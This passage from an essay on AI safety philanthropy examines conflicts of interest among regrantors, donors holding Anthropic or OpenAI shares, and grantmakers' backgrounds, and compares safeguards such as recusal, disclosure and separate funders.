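A flat fee would remove this incentive, but careless evaluators would earn as much as careful ones unless funders stopped inviting people whose grants turned out badly.

### Regrantors with jobs at AI companies and grantees

Conflicts of interest are built into regranting. Manifund wants its regrantors to make "local" grants within their own networks, so a ban on funding acquaintances would defeat the purpose. It has also looked for regrantors from competing AI companies to widen the range of projects its regrantors notice. Its 2025 regrantors included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, and Tamay Besiroglu of Mechanize. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu had earlier received Manifund grants.

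Manifund lets regrantors fund projects that they advise or are otherwise involved in, but says it examines those grants more strictly. Dan Hendrycks, for example, granted $250,000 to a publishing project at the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. Manifund generally doesn't let regrantors use the grants to pay their own salaries.

A tester might also go easy on an AI company whose employees helped it get started. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026), three regrantors gave Apollo Research $335,000 in 2023. Two of them, Evan Hubinger and Tristan Hume, worked at Anthropic, and Apollo later tested Anthropic's models. In 2025, Apollo advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, which is some evidence against favoritism. The money also came from Manifund's donor, not from Anthropic. But Manifund considers the regrants a significant part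 of Apollo's early funding, even though they followed $2 million from larger funders.

Manifund's grant form includes a section for conflicts of interest. Hubinger wrote "None" in that section for one grant to an independent researcher. Ryan Kidd disclosed several conflicts on Manifund's page for Mikołaj Kniejski's plan to compare the cost-effectiveness of AI safety organizations, which Kidd helped fund. He co-directs MATS, a training program that such a study might cover, and he sat on the board of another group and advised several more. He also said that his future as a regrantor probably depended on the success of projects he had funded.

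Kidd paid for only some of the project, partly to reduce his conflict of interest, and asked Kniejski to publish the key results. Publishing them would have made it harder to hide results that were unfavorable to MATS. Kniejski later dropped the project, so nobody found out how well this safeguard worked.

### Donors who own shares in AI companies

An evaluator with no conflicts of interest may still work for a donor who has one. Donors who hold shares in Anthropic or OpenAI could lose money if the groups they fund persuade governments to restrict those companies.

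In 2026 one critic argued that money from Anthropic's founders and employees would hardly ever go to such groups. He expected these donors to assume that researchers can make superintelligent AI safe within a few years, that building more powerful models helps them do it, and that technical research reduces risk better than activism or strict regulation. The money would then pay for researchers who don't "rock the boat," while people who consider Anthropic reckless would be pushed out. He also feared that the research would reassure legislators and make them less likely to act.

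The essay he was answering agreed that most of the money would probably go to technical research, and that this was a problem because political advocacy was already short of funds. But it said the research was worth doing even if nobody knew whether it could succeed, and proposed that other donors fund what Anthropic's donors left out.

To separate the financial motive from donors' beliefs, suppose an Anthropic employee keeps $2 million of shares and has another $8 million in a donor-advised fund. She is considering a $1 million grant to an advocacy charity. The grant would raise the chance of a strict safety law by 0.1 percentage points, and the law would cut the value of Anthropic's shares by 10%.

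- Her own shares lose $200 in expected value (0.001 × 10% × $2 million).
- The shares in her donor-advised fund lose $800. If the fund sells them first, this loss disappears.
- The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, with about $74 billion in shares, would lose $7.4 million from the same grant.

The financial motive is therefore tiny for one employee but large for a fund with a large stake in the company. It is also large for the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is mostly OpenAI stock. For employees, beliefs and loyalty probably matter more than money. Many took the job because they think it is good to have a safety-minded company among the leading AI companies, and they would still think so after selling their shares.

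Some shareholders fund groups that want to restrain AI companies. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, in which Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also invested. In 2025 Tallinn's money supported MIRI, whose leaders want an international halt to the development of superintelligence. SFF also recommended $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, which monitors AI companies' safety practices. But Tallinn had been funding this kind of work for years before Anthropic existed, so he may not be typical of people who became rich by working there. Anthropic's support for Public First Action shows that the company will pay to promote some safeguards, but not that it would support rules it opposes.

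A 2026 recommender reported in *SFF is very suboptimal* that SFF had recently tried eligibility policies meant to avoid funding a large share of "advocacy" projects. The recommender didn't connect these policies with anyone's shareholdings, and a funder can have other reasons to avoid advocacy, including legal ones. But if SFF keeps such a policy, advocacy groups will lose some access to one of the few large funders that support them.

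Staff at a funder can have financial conflicts too. Open Philanthropy's conflict-of-interest policy includes a list of restricted securities and bans trading on inside information, and the organization's legal team reviews conflicts. These rules stop employees from profiting from what they learn about a company, but they don't address whether the donor's own investments affect which groups get money.

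### A survey of grantmakers' backgrounds

The head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that has since closed, argued in 2025 that AI safety grantmakers were too similar to one another and to the people they funded. For a series on AI governance funding, he looked up the AI safety grantmaking staff of Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF on LinkedIn and in official biographies.

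He found six people who had worked in philanthropy or at nonprofits outside effective altruism. One had spent a decade in a senior fundraising job, three had been team leaders or front-line staff, and two had briefly held roles that seemed unrelated to grantmaking. As far as he could tell, none had made grants for a traditional foundation.

He also counted about four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate on the grantmaking teams, and about three researchers for every advocate in American AI governance. He thought grantmakers might be more comfortable judging research and might favor researchers they were friendly with. The similar ratios are consistent with this, but they would also appear if funders and grantees hired from the same small pool of people.

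His remedy was a written scoring system. He had spent five years helping about 30 counties award money to homelessness programs. A program could earn up to 3 points for enrolling clients in health insurance, for example, and up to 8 for providing as many apartments as it had promised. Independent judges scored the criteria that couldn't be measured by counting, and the final rankings were public. A judge who wanted to help a friend would have had to lie about whether the program met a specific standard. He argued that AI safety grantmakers, by contrast, could favor a friend without noticing.

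He had an obvious interest in the argument. The large funders had turned down his group, and he complained that Open Philanthropy had never told him how many bills or meetings with officials it expected for $2 million. A scoring system that counted such things would probably have suited an advocacy group better than the judgement of people who preferred research. His interest doesn't affect the count of grantmakers' backgrounds, which other people could check. He sent the five funders a draft a week before publishing. Several people sent corrections, but he didn't think any changed his main point.

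The survey shows what experience the grantmakers lacked but doesn't establish that they made worse decisions as a result. He accepted that effective altruists choose better causes than traditional foundations do, and claimed only that the foundations have better ways of choosing grants within a cause. His best example came from a field where evaluators can measure results by counting apartments. In AI policy, awarding points for bills edited or meetings held would encourage groups to do more of both, whether or not that reduced risk. He recognized part of this problem and would have let grantmakers overrule the score if they explained why in writing.

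His claim that grantmakers had no formal criteria for most AI governance applications also needs some qualification. Coefficient Giving has since published criteria for its governance grants, and the Long-Term Future Fund scored its applications. But a grantmaker who favored a friend would not have to justify it point by point under either system.

### When the best-informed people are the applicant's friends

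The usual defence of these arrangements is that in a small field, the people who know an applicant's work well are often friends or colleagues. The Long-Term Future Fund took this view in its conflict-of-interest policy. Managers had to step aside from applications from anyone who was their romantic partner or had been in the past year. For most other ties, the fund relied on disclosure because its managers had decided that few conflicts should stop a grant.

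A defender of this approach worried that if managers with conflicts recused themselves, the others would have to rely on their judgment that a grant was good or miss some of the best opportunities. A critic agreed that this would be bad but thought the fund was responsible for finding a stricter policy that avoided it. The critic also noticed that the fund had no procedure for when several managers recused themselves at once.

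The defence of letting fund managers evaluate their friends holds if what they know about the applicants improves their decisions more than bias worsens them. Suppose 100 people who know a certain manager apply to a fund, and half of their projects are good. Managers who don't know them approve 60% of the good projects and 40% of the bad ones, so 60% of their grants go to good projects. The manager who knows them recognizes and approves 90% of the good projects, but also approves 40% of the bad ones out of kindness. As a result, 45 of that manager's 65 grants, or 69%, go to good projects. That share would fall below 60% only if the manager approved more than 60% of the bad projects.

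Unconnected applicants still lose out. In this example, a good project has a 90% chance of approval if its founder knows the right manager and a 60% chance otherwise. People without friends in the field most need an impartial process and are the least likely to find out that they were at a disadvantage.

SFF's 2021 rule was a reasonable compromise because it let conflicted recommenders answer questions without deciding the grant. Some review panels define conflicts more strictly. Under one written policy, anyone who submits a proposal in a funding round automatically has a material conflict, and so does the spouse, partner, parent, child or sibling of anyone named on an application. The policy would clearly cover MIRI's leaders, but the panel's co-chairs decide all other cases, which would include friends, former colleagues and housemates.

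### Which safeguards change decisions?

| Safeguard | Best evidence that it has changed a decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal | In 2025, conflicted recommenders' tracks gave very little to MIRI and Lightcone Infrastructure | Friends and colleagues can still fund the group |
| Disclosure | Kidd paid only part of the cost of Kniejski's study | Readers don't know how much to discount, and some evaluators are anonymous |
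| Outside reviewers | No documented case of a reviewer reversing a conflicted grant | They may know too little, or come from the same circle |
| Separate funders | SFF recommended $2.9 million for MIRI and Lightcone after Good Ventures had stopped funding groups like them | Funders often share advisers and beliefs |

The evidence for separate funders is the clearest, but it mainly shows that funders with different tastes choose different groups. Having several funders also makes recusal less of a problem, since an applicant who loses a supporter at one can look for support at another. Tallinn has also given up some control over the decisions. According to Mowshowitz, he created SFF largely so that he could honestly tell people that he didn't decide where his donations went. Otherwise, anyone he talked to might have been trying to raise money from him.

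SFF invites the public to suggest recommenders and says it adds some with different viewpoints each year (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026). This makes it harder for one circle of friends to keep control, although the funder still helps decide whom to invite. Outsiders learn about problems mainly from recommenders who are willing to speak. One recommender said SFF had suggested they wait to write about their greatest concern until it settled a policy in September 2026.

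Nobody appears to have checked whether grants with conflicts of interest turn out worse than others. SFF would find this difficult because it generally doesn't follow what grantees do after a grant. Manifund could do it more easily because it publishes its regrants and asks regrantors about their conflicts. A reviewer could compare the results of similar regrants with and without declared conflicts. If the conflicted grants did just as well, that would support Manifund's preference for funding people regrantors already know.
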